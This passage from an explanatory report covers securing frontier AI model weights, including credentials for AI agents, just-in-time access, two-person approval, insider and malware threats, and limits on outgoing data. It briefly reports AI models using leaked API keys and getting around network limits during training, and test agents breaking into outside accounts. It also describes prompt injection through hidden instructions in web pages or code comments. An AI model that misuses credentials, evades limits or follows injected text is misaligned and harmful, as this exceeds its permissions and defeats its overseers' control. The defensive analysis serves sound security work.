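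It is uncertain how much short-lived credentials would have helped Fireworks, because neither Greig nor 杨 explains how the intruder got the internal credentials or how long they were meant to stay valid. In the second breach, the intruder reached real development machines through the company that hosted them. Attestation based on the host's own signed documents could still have approved those machines. A developer that rents processors should ask what the provider's administrators can run on them, and should keep finished weights off the provider's machines unless it would trust the provider with a copy.

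After the breaches, Fireworks replaced service accounts and credentials, removed excess privileges and made it harder for an intruder to create new credentials, according to 杨.

### Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent often runs with its user's credentials, so a coding agent on a researcher's laptop may be able to read every SSH key, cloud token and saved password that the researcher can. The agent needs few of these, and it can misuse them without an attacker's help. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models had used leaked keys and got around network limits. Developers should assume that an agent may try any credential it can find.

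Outsiders might misuse a researcher's agent too, by hiding instructions in a web page or a code comment that the agent might follow with the researcher's permissions. Attackers also use their own agents. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system carried out an intrusion that reached several credentials used by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

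Many agents get permanent keys because their setup instructions call for them. Popular guides to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to other software, recommended putting keys directly in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

A safer design gives the agent its own identity and a separate credential for each task:

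1. The researcher logs in with a security key and describes the task, such as fixing a bug in the evaluation code.
2. A credential service issues a token for that task. The token names both the researcher and the agent, lasts an hour, and can change one code repository. It never grants more than the researcher is allowed to do.
3. The service gives the token to a proxy, a program that runs outside the agent's isolated workspace. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which checks them and adds the token.
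4. The repository records both names, so an investigator can distinguish the agent's changes from the researcher's.
5. When the task ends, the service cancels the token.

The proxy matters because agents keep records of what they read, and Cursor's attacker found credentials in such records. An agent that never sees the token can't copy it into a log, a code change or a message. It can still misuse whatever the proxy allows, so the proxy should accept only the actions the task needs, and a person should approve anything hard to reverse, such as publishing code.

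Large tasks may involve hundreds of agents, some started by other agents. Each new agent should get its own token, with no more permissions and no later expiry time than the token of the agent that started it. Otherwise, an agent restricted to one repository could start another with wider access. The service should also be able to cancel all of a task's tokens at once, because nobody could find and stop hundreds of agents individually in an emergency.

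Very few agents need a token that grants access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights. An agent that tests a new model can send it questions through an inference server and record the answers. The server uses its own job identity to read the weights, and the agent's token only permits sending questions to the server.

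## Limiting who can reach the weights, and for how long

If researchers and agents can do most of their work through an inference server, few people need direct access to the weights. Those who do may be debugging a damaged checkpoint, studying the calculations inside a model or setting up a copy in a new data centre. These tasks require privileged access, which is permission to do something that could expose or damage a whole system, such as reading the weights or changing who may read them.

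Many companies grant privileged access once and leave it in place, which is called standing access. Just-in-time access instead gives someone permission for a stated purpose and removes it automatically, often within hours.

### A four-hour request

An engineer finds that a new checkpoint gives nonsense answers and wants to inspect its files. With just-in-time access, the request might go like this:

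1. **Request.** The engineer names the checkpoint, asks to read it for four hours, and gives a reason with a link to the bug report.
2. **Checks.** The access service asks for a new signature from the engineer's security key and confirms that the request comes from a company laptop with up-to-date software. It also checks that the engineer is on the list of people allowed to ask.
3. **Approval.** A second person who understands the work reads the request and approves it with their own security key.
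4. **Temporary role.** The service gives the engineer a role, perhaps through a short-lived certificate, that opens only this checkpoint.
5. **Recording.** The log links every file the engineer opens to the request, the reason and the approver.
6. **Removal.** After four hours, the service removes the role and closes any open connections.

A thief who copied the engineer's session token the following weekend could not use it to open the weights.

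### From 16,800 account-hours to 80

One way to measure exposure is in account-hours, the number of accounts with access multiplied by the hours they have it. If 100 people have permanent access, the exposure is 100 × 168 = 16,800 account-hours a week. Twenty approved four-hour sessions a week total 80 account-hours, or 1/210 as much.

Just-in-time access helps most against a thief who can use a stolen login only briefly. With permanent access, any of the 100 accounts would open the weights at any time, whereas with just-in-time access a randomly chosen account would open them about 0.5 per cent of the time (80 of 16,800 account-hours a week). If all the sessions fall within a 40-hour working week, that rises to 2 per cent during those hours.

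An intruder who can wait has much better odds. Suppose each of the 20 weekly sessions is equally likely to go to any of the 100 people. An intruder who controls one person's laptop has an 18 per cent chance that its owner will open a session within a week (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 55 per cent chance within four weeks (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). The value of just-in-time access therefore depends partly on how quickly the security team finds intruders.

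### Where the process fails

Many access requests are too broad. An engineer who needs one file may ask for the whole store because that is easier, or for a week of access in case the work overruns. Even four hours is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model, so a time limit alone would not protect it. The service should offer narrow roles for common tasks and require stronger reasons for broad ones. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, that used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles to staff. People checked the suggestions in case GPT-4 proposed the wrong role.

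Like device-bound sessions, the checks on the person and device fail if malware is already running on the engineer's laptop. An approver who phones the engineer about an unexpected request might catch this.

Approval can also become routine. At twenty requests a week, or 1,040 a year, approvers will probably have accepted hundreds of legitimate requests before any that comes from an attacker, and may have stopped reading them. The security team can test for this by occasionally submitting bad requests and measuring how often approvers refuse them. The form can also require the approver to enter a detail from the bug report, so that one click is not enough.

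An attacker who controls both the requester's and an approver's account can approve their own request. If each of ten approvers' accounts has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With three approvers it is 14 per cent, but engineers would wait longer for approval. Real compromises are not independent, because one phishing campaign may catch several members of a team. Approvers should therefore come from a different team from the requester, and the service should choose the approver for each request.

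At SL4, RAND adds a delay, for example at least 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to the weights can be approved. This stops an attacker who has several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. A developer could apply the same delay to unusual requests, such as a person's first request to copy a model.

Temporary roles and automatic removal can fail without anyone noticing. An engineer may still have access through an old project group, and removing a role does not delete copies the engineer has already made. A background job may also keep running after the role ends. The service should stop such jobs, and the security team should regularly test whether an account can still open the weights after its role expires.

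Logs are useful only if somebody examines them. At SL3, RAND asks for automatic detection of unusual activity as well as manual checks of a sample.

Access lasted too long in an incident at Anthropic, though it involved the use of models and not their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access remained available for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. If the key had expired within hours, the contractors might have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, giving Anthropic more chances to notice.

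The same problem can arise with outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" as one of seven security risks of such testing, and includes time-bound access among the principles behind its safeguards. A developer can set an evaluator's account to expire when the contract ends, so that nobody has to remember to close it.

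### RAND's limits at SL3

RAND's SL3 rules say that nobody should have persistent access to the weights and that at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. They also cap the number of people with each kind of access:

| Kind of access | What it allows | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Output-limited | Running any code on the weights, but taking out only a little data | 100 |
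| Direct, on an isolated network | Reading the weights freely on computers with no outside connections | 50 |
| Copying | Making a new copy of the weights | 20 |

RAND gives an example output limit of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, or less than 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. People on the isolated network cannot bring storage or other electronic devices into or out of the room. Every full copy needs separate approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The caps do not limit how many people can use the model to answer questions.

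Capping the number of people with access matters because every authorised account is another target. If each account had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of compromise in a year, a company with 1,000 authorised people would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one compromised account. With 100 people the chance would be 39 per cent, and with 20 about 10 per cent.

The two-person rule for code blocks another way to steal the weights. Someone who can change the program that guards the weights could add a line that sends them elsewhere, even without permission to read them. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example with a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly. It also recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, even though this may cause a significant delay.

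The rule against persistent access is vaguer, because RAND asks for periodic renewal but gives no maximum period. If 100 people kept continuous access by renewing it every 30 days, exposure would still be 16,800 account-hours a week. Matching the time limit to the task would be better.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The caps in the SL3 rules are a compromise between these views, so having 110 people with access instead of 100 does not by itself make a company unsafe. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights builds on the same levels.

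### The cost to researchers

These limits would most affect interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers. Popular tools for interpretability and debugging give the user full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 rules do not allow outside an isolated network. A researcher who wants to try twenty ideas in an afternoon can't wait for a new approval each time. On an isolated network they could work freely, but they would have to go to a particular room and leave their phone outside.

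The time lost to waiting grows with the number of requests. If 20 requests a week each cause a 30-minute wait, the company loses at most ten hours of work a week. If 100 researchers each had to make a request every working day, it could lose 250 hours a week, more than six people's full-time work.

A developer can reduce requests for access to the weights by building limited tools for the tasks that cause the most requests. RAND suggests, for example, a service that lets researchers train a model further by sending in data and receiving the results of its calculations, without seeing the weights. The security team has to examine such tools carefully, because somebody could copy the whole model even with a function that returns only one weight at a time, by running it repeatedly.

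Anthropic has been testing stricter isolation. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost, and it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on giving the prototypes physical security to match, and its October update gave no figure for the lost productivity.

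### Administrators who can grant themselves access

An administrator of the identity provider may not need anyone's approval to reach the weights. With the highest privileges, they could add themselves to the group of approvers, register a new security key to a researcher's account or turn off the approval rule. A cloud administrator could change the permissions on the weight store, create a long-lived access key or copy the disk of a machine that holds a checkpoint. If a developer lets 20 people copy the weights and another 15 administrators could give themselves the same permission, a total of 35 people could copy them.

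Administrators should request their own powerful roles just in time, with approval from another administrator. Even a start-up with two administrators can do this. The company can also keep its access rules in files and require two people to approve each change. OpenAI's 2024 account describes a similar arrangement for infrastructure code. It also describes automated checks that enforced the expected settings each time the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day. Such checks can catch or reverse changes an administrator makes by hand.

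One team can manage the encrypted weight files while another manages the decryption keys. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account in one team still lacks either the files or the keys. This works only if no single administrator can change both sets of permissions.

Administrators should not be able to edit the record of their own actions. RAND's SL4 rules protect logs with hardware, such as a one-way connection that sends them to a separate network. Alerts about new administrators or changed approval rules should go to someone outside the administrators' team.

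A developer that rents machines also has to trust the cloud company's administrators, whom its own approval service cannot control. Confidential computing may eventually reduce this dependence. It uses special hardware to protect the weights while they are in use, and releases the decryption key only to approved code. RAND found overwhelming support for it among experts, but in 2024 the versions for AI processors were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attacks.

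Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should restrict or monitor the ability of everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, to get around the rules on using models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

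### Break-glass accounts

Staff still need a way in when the normal controls fail, for example when the identity provider goes down or a mistake in a login rule locks out every administrator. A break-glass account bypasses the normal login process so that staff can fix the problem, but that bypass also makes the account very useful to an intruder.

A company should have at least two emergency access accounts, in case one fails. Each can have its own security key, kept in a sealed bag in a safe, with the safes at different sites. If one group can open the safe and another knows the key's PIN, nobody can use the account alone. These accounts can't rely on single sign-on, because they have to work when the identity provider is down. Administrators may have to exempt them from device checks and other rules that could lock them out, but should still require the security key.

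They should also exempt it from the automatic disabling of unused accounts, which would turn it off long before anyone needed it.

Staff should test each account every few months and after any major change to the login rules. In a drill, they take the key from the safe, log in, repair a deliberately broken test rule and confirm that the security team received an alert. They then change the PIN and seal the key in a new bag. They should also do this when anyone who knew the PIN leaves.

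These accounts are unusually easy to monitor because nobody uses them for ordinary work. Outside a planned drill, every login or failed attempt should immediately alert several people, through a channel that works even if the identity provider is down.

A break-glass account should be able to repair the login system but not open the weights or release their decryption keys. Inference servers and training jobs have their own identities, so they can often keep running for a while without human access to the weights. The emergency access to encryption keys that experts described to RAND is much wider than most emergencies require.

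At SL5, RAND goes further and bars any alternative way to recover the keys. A company that followed this rule and lost a model's key could lose the model permanently, so the rule makes sense mainly for defence against the most capable states.

### What developers have disclosed

In its 2024 account, now two and a half years old, OpenAI said that staff needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and that this access expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, because research sometimes required rapid changes.

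In May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures it had adopted under ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic said these measures were meant to stop criminal groups and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers. It was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

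OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives a shorter description of the controls on unreleased weights. The descriptions compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by another person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access expires automatically | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Stated reason for access | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
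| Kind of login | Not stated for weights | Physical security key | "multi-factor authentication" |
| Number of people with access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A control marked "Not stated" may still exist, because both companies withhold some details to avoid helping attackers. But outsiders cannot check either company against RAND's caps without knowing how many people have access.

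OpenAI's framework is also the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, so its promises matter more than those in a blog post. But its wording would allow codes from an authenticator app as a second factor.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had changed its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other measures. The 2024 account had already described expiring access to sensitive resources, so the 2026 changes may have concerned other permissions. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards as a whole had caused great cost and delay to its research.

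In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. Under its roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and would use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It aims to broadly strengthen its internal systems by July 2027.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's levels to state the company's goals. They recommended security roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate research. These recommendations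 are targets, and do not show who can currently open either company's weights.

The earlier estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 came from *Security*, a talk by Lisa Thiergart dated 30 May 2025. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people preparing for SL5, added that some laboratories still seemed to be much lower and that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids. The estimate was informal, and 18 months later it may well be out of date.

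### Stated practice and audited practice

Almost everything known about these access controls comes from the developers, and outside checks cover only part of it. In 2024, OpenAI said that a security consultancy had tested its research environment by trying to break in, but that the company was still exploring which compliance standards to apply there. Its 2026 framework lists SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security.

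Anthropic has both of these and two other certifications. It also said that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Their review is useful evidence about the design, but a well-designed approval system can still fail if staff find a way around it.

General security certifications are weak evidence about access to weights, because each covers only the systems and controls in its scope. Neither company's account includes an auditor's finding that nobody can open the weights without a second approval.

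An auditor could test these limits by trying to open a dummy weights file with only one approval, then through an administrator's account, and then after the permission had expired. They could also count every account that can read or copy the real weights, including administrators who could grant themselves access, and compare the total with RAND's caps. A developer could publish the results without revealing how its defences work.

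## What strong login cannot stop

Security keys, short sessions and approvals help verify who is requesting the weights and whether they are allowed to have them. They do much less to stop someone who misuses genuine permission or gets to the files without going through these checks. RAND sorted 38 attack methods into nine categories, and phishing-resistant login blocks most of the attacks in only one category.

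| RAND's category | Effect of phishing-resistant login | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Mostly none | A flaw in image software gave researchers control of OpenAI's forum server |
| Compromising existing credentials | Blocks phishing and password guessing; slows an intruder who already has a foothold | Security keys stopped the 2022 attack on Cloudflare |
| Undermining the access control system itself | None | Storm-0558 forged tokens with Microsoft's key |
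| Bypassing the main security system | None | Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups |
| AI-specific attacks | Mostly none | A customer trains a rival model on the answers it pays for |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | None | Malware reached isolated computers in Iran's nuclear programme |
| Unauthorised physical access | Slows a thief who steals a laptop but lacks the PIN | A $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer |
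| Supply chain attacks | None | A thief used tokens that Drift held for its customers |
| Human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted staff) | None, though it makes the culprit easier to identify | An employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model |

Strong login directly blocks only about three of the 38 attack methods: tricking people into giving up a login, guessing passwords and using exposed ones. But it is more useful than that count suggests, because RAND gave amateurs roughly even odds of success with only three methods, and strong login directly blocks two of them.

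Two of the AI-specific methods, extraction and distillation, do not require access to the weights file. In distillation, a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. A strong login confirms only that the rival has an account. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

### Authorised insiders

A dishonest employee logs in with their own security key, and every check passes because they are who they claim to be. Someone who takes a job to steal the weights may receive a key on their first day. An employee under threat from a criminal or a foreign government can still use their key to log in.

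RAND counted two leaks of leading models, and both seem to have begun with people who had permission to access them. Meta gave its model to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy soon appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak of its model on an employee of a customer with early access.

Strong login does help investigators. If staff use login codes, an employee whose account was used to copy the weights can plausibly say that somebody phished them. That claim is less plausible if staff use a hardware key and a PIN, although malware could still be the explanation.

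Catching an insider during the theft is harder, because stealing can look like ordinary work. Suppose staff open weights files 2,000 times a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags one in every thousand. The security team would get two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a working year, and perhaps one real alarm or none in that year. After a few months, the team may well stop checking the alarms closely.

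RAND's SL3 measures include decoys, known as honeypots. A developer could create a fake checkpoint that nobody needs, so any attempt to open it deserves investigation. Decoys probably work better against intruders and curious staff than against a senior researcher who knows where the real files are.

Two-person approval stops one insider acting alone, but not two who cooperate. The most dependable protection is to limit what insiders can take, through tools that never release the full weights and firm caps on how much data can leave. These measures don't depend on judging employees' intentions.

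### Malware on a logged-in computer

Malware on a researcher's computer can wait for the researcher to log in and then send its own requests. Token binding only forces the malware to send those requests from that computer.

Requiring a touch on a security key for each sensitive action gives limited protection, because most keys have no screen and their signatures do not describe the action. If a researcher clicks to start a small test, malware could request a copy of the checkpoint instead, and the researcher would unknowingly approve the copy by touching the key. A separate device that displays the exact request, such as the approver's computer, gives someone a chance to notice the switch.

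The better defence is to keep malware off the computers that can reach the weights. At SL4, RAND recommends devices with few ways in, such as a Chromebook, which has limited interfaces. It also helps to let fewer computers reach the weights. If each computer had a 0.5 per cent chance of infection in a year, a company using 2,000 ordinary laptops could expect ten infections a year. With 50 dedicated computers, it could expect one every four years, and fewer if those computers were locked down.

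An attacker can also infect a computer by hand, for example with the USB cable RAND mentions, so staff should use only cables and accessories the company supplies.

### Software flaws that skip the login

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, which sells security testing, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The chain of flaws they list includes no phishing or stolen password.

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe two main weaknesses. OpenAI's public help forum ran software that used a faulty image-processing library, which let the researchers take control of the forum's server. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on let the researchers move from the forum into those accounts. Any user or employee who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT account and of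 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's internal code. The researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change to that code as proof, then stopped. They say they compromised several employees' accounts, though the proof they describe needed only one. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Danny Bradbury, 2026) and CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mention only one compromised account.

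The work took less than 72 hours. According to Danny Bradbury, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not produce a reliable attack. The newly released Opus 5 helped the researchers build one overnight. The library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the forum's version did not include the correction.

OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. In a comment that rootxharsh and colleagues published, OpenAI said its reward programme explicitly excluded testing the forum and that the payment was only for the flaw on its own side.

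A security key would probably not have prevented this, because the attack exploited what happened after people logged in. This is an inference, since neither the researchers nor Bradbury describes how the employees logged in. There is no sign that the researchers got near any weights. But internal code can show where weights are kept and which programs protect them, and a thief would have gone further than the researchers' harmless proposal.

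A developer can reduce this risk by giving staff separate, unlinked accounts for public websites and internal code. It also has to install security fixes quickly, even for libraries that seem minor. RAND's SL3 rules require two independent layers of security, on the assumption that some attackers know of flaws nobody has fixed. The layers should not share software, because one flaw could then let an attacker through both.

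AI agents under test also broke into outside accounts in 2026, including four accounts on four services that OpenAI disclosed.

### Suppliers with their own access

A developer's login rules cover its own staff but not a supplier's employees and programs, which log in to the supplier's systems under the supplier's rules. The Okta breaches reached customers through logins of this kind.

RAND distinguishes between vendors with access to information, products the developer installs, and outside code the developer builds into its own software. Login rules can cover a vendor's staff only if those staff have to use the developer's own identity provider. The rules don't protect against a network device that arrives with a hidden flaw, or a software package that someone altered before the developer downloaded it. At SL3, RAND expects a developer to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including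 air conditioners.

One remedy is to avoid depending on a single supplier for anything critical. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of measures meant to stop the most capable states, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities. If each supplier had a 2 per cent chance of delivering a compromised device, the chance that both did would be 0.04 per cent, provided the risks were independent, which they might not be if both suppliers bought the same chip.

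### Forgotten copies of weights

Strong login protects a route to the weights. A copy somewhere else may have another route, with an old password or none at all.

Training runs quickly create many copies of a model's weights. A run that saves a one-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 30 days produces 720 checkpoints. If an automatic clean-up deletes 99 per cent, about seven remain, and any of the later ones may be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

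Searching for very large files finds many of these copies, but software often splits a checkpoint into hundreds of smaller pieces. The search should also look for the file formats that training software uses, and cover backups, test systems and rented machines.

Encryption makes a missed copy less dangerous. If the training software encrypts each checkpoint before saving it and keeps the decryption key in a central system, someone who finds the file still has to get the key. The company can also make every encrypted copy of an old checkpoint useless by deleting its key. Encryption doesn't protect a copy that a researcher decrypted and saved.

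### The cryptography behind every login

Security keys, login tokens and certificates all rely on public-key signatures, which are safe only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, and will move critical systems sooner.

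The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, so outsiders can't tell whether any login is at risk. A developer should still prepare, because anyone who could calculate private keys for a common signature algorithm could forge a token for any employee. The SolarWinds attackers also forged tokens, but they first broke in to steal the key.

The danger would differ between keys. Anyone can download an identity provider's public key, so an attacker could start work on it immediately. The public half of a researcher's security key is normally stored only by the sites where it is registered, so an attacker would first have to obtain it from one of them. Replacement could therefore go in this order:

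1. **List the signatures.** The security team finds every system that creates or checks one, including suppliers' systems.
2. **Replace the central keys.** The identity provider and certificate authorities start signing with a post-quantum algorithm. Each application and server first needs software that can check the new signatures.
3. **Replace each person's key.** Staff register new key pairs, because nobody can convert an old pair to a new algorithm.
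4. **Stop accepting the old algorithm.** Until then, an attacker can forge the old kind of signature.

FIDO2 can accommodate new algorithms, because each site specifies which ones it accepts, but many security keys can't be updated to use them. Manufacturers lock the firmware, the software built into the key, so that malware can't alter it. A company with 2,000 employees and two of these keys each would have to buy and register 4,000 new ones. Some laptops' security chips may need replacing too.

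Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420. Written as text, that is about 3,200 of the roughly 4,000 characters that browsers allow for a cookie, so some applications that keep signed tokens in cookies will need changes.

Replacing people's keys is safest while the old ones are still trustworthy, because a researcher can then use an existing key to approve the new one. If someone breaks the algorithm behind the old keys first, that approval proves nothing and staff may have to register again in person. Phone scammers would also exploit the confusion, because staff really would need new security keys.

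Encrypted traffic needs attention even sooner. A forged signature is useful only while some system still accepts it, but a spy who records weights travelling between data centres today could decrypt them years later if the key exchange used a weak algorithm.

New algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in real use was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking cryptography because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway, though not if AI breaks all of them. For its most important signing keys, a developer could require signatures from both an old and a new algorithm during the transition, so a forger would have to break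 both.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who abuses a valid identity, whether as an insider, through malware or by forgery, still has to move the weights out. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where weights are stored. The figures below show how much this limit matters for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy all 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 250-gigabyte compressed version |
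|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need an exact copy. Software can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and often lowers quality only a little. The leaked Mistral model was compressed. Part of a model may also be valuable, especially to a rival that can afford to train the rest. A developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

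The bandwidth limit must apply to all outgoing data combined, or a thief could split the theft across several accounts. It should also be set in hardware that an administrator cannot reconfigure remotely. It does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines a physical limit on bandwidth with a rule that any larger transfer between protected areas must travel on encrypted media.

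A very low limit on outgoing data suits stored weights and some research, but not a public service. If a server sends text to 1,000 customers at 200 bytes per second each, it sends 720 megabytes an hour, which is 1,800 times the lowest limit in the table. An intruder who filled that channel with weights could send a terabyte in 58 days. The developer can at least compare the data leaving each server with the answers it has produced, and investigate any excess.

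### Where to spend money once logins are strong

Some security specialists would say that a company with good logins should spend its next security dollar on other defences. RAND found that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation against the others, which supports this view. Security keys are also cheap, and buying better ones would add little protection.

Recent events suggest that software flaws are a particular risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies believed organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of those companies sell security products, but Hacktron's quick success with Claude independently supports the warning.

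The argument is right only if "strong" also describes account recovery and the credentials that software uses. A company that has issued security keys may still let its help desk replace them after a phone call, or leave permanent credentials in its training scripts. It should fix those problems first, because most of the later defences, such as two-person approval, depend on verifying identity reliably.

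With all of that in place, amateurs can do little except exploit software that the developer has not updated. Skilled individuals may do better than RAND expected in 2024, because AI can now help them find and exploit flaws. Criminal groups can still bribe an employee or attack a supplier, and insiders already have access. The best defenses to add next against all of these attackers are probably faster software updates, dedicated computers for work on the weights, and limits on outgoing data.

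RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely to be infeasible for criminal syndicates, insiders and weaker attackers, but feasible for the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* addresses this threat with measures that have little to do with login. It puts the weights in isolated enclaves, on a network with no outside connections, where only approved code can run. The buildings follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold classified information, including protection against signals that leak from equipment.

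Few companies could work this way today, and a start-up that still has local passwords would waste its money trying. Even a company that managed it might struggle against its own government. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, and it warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.
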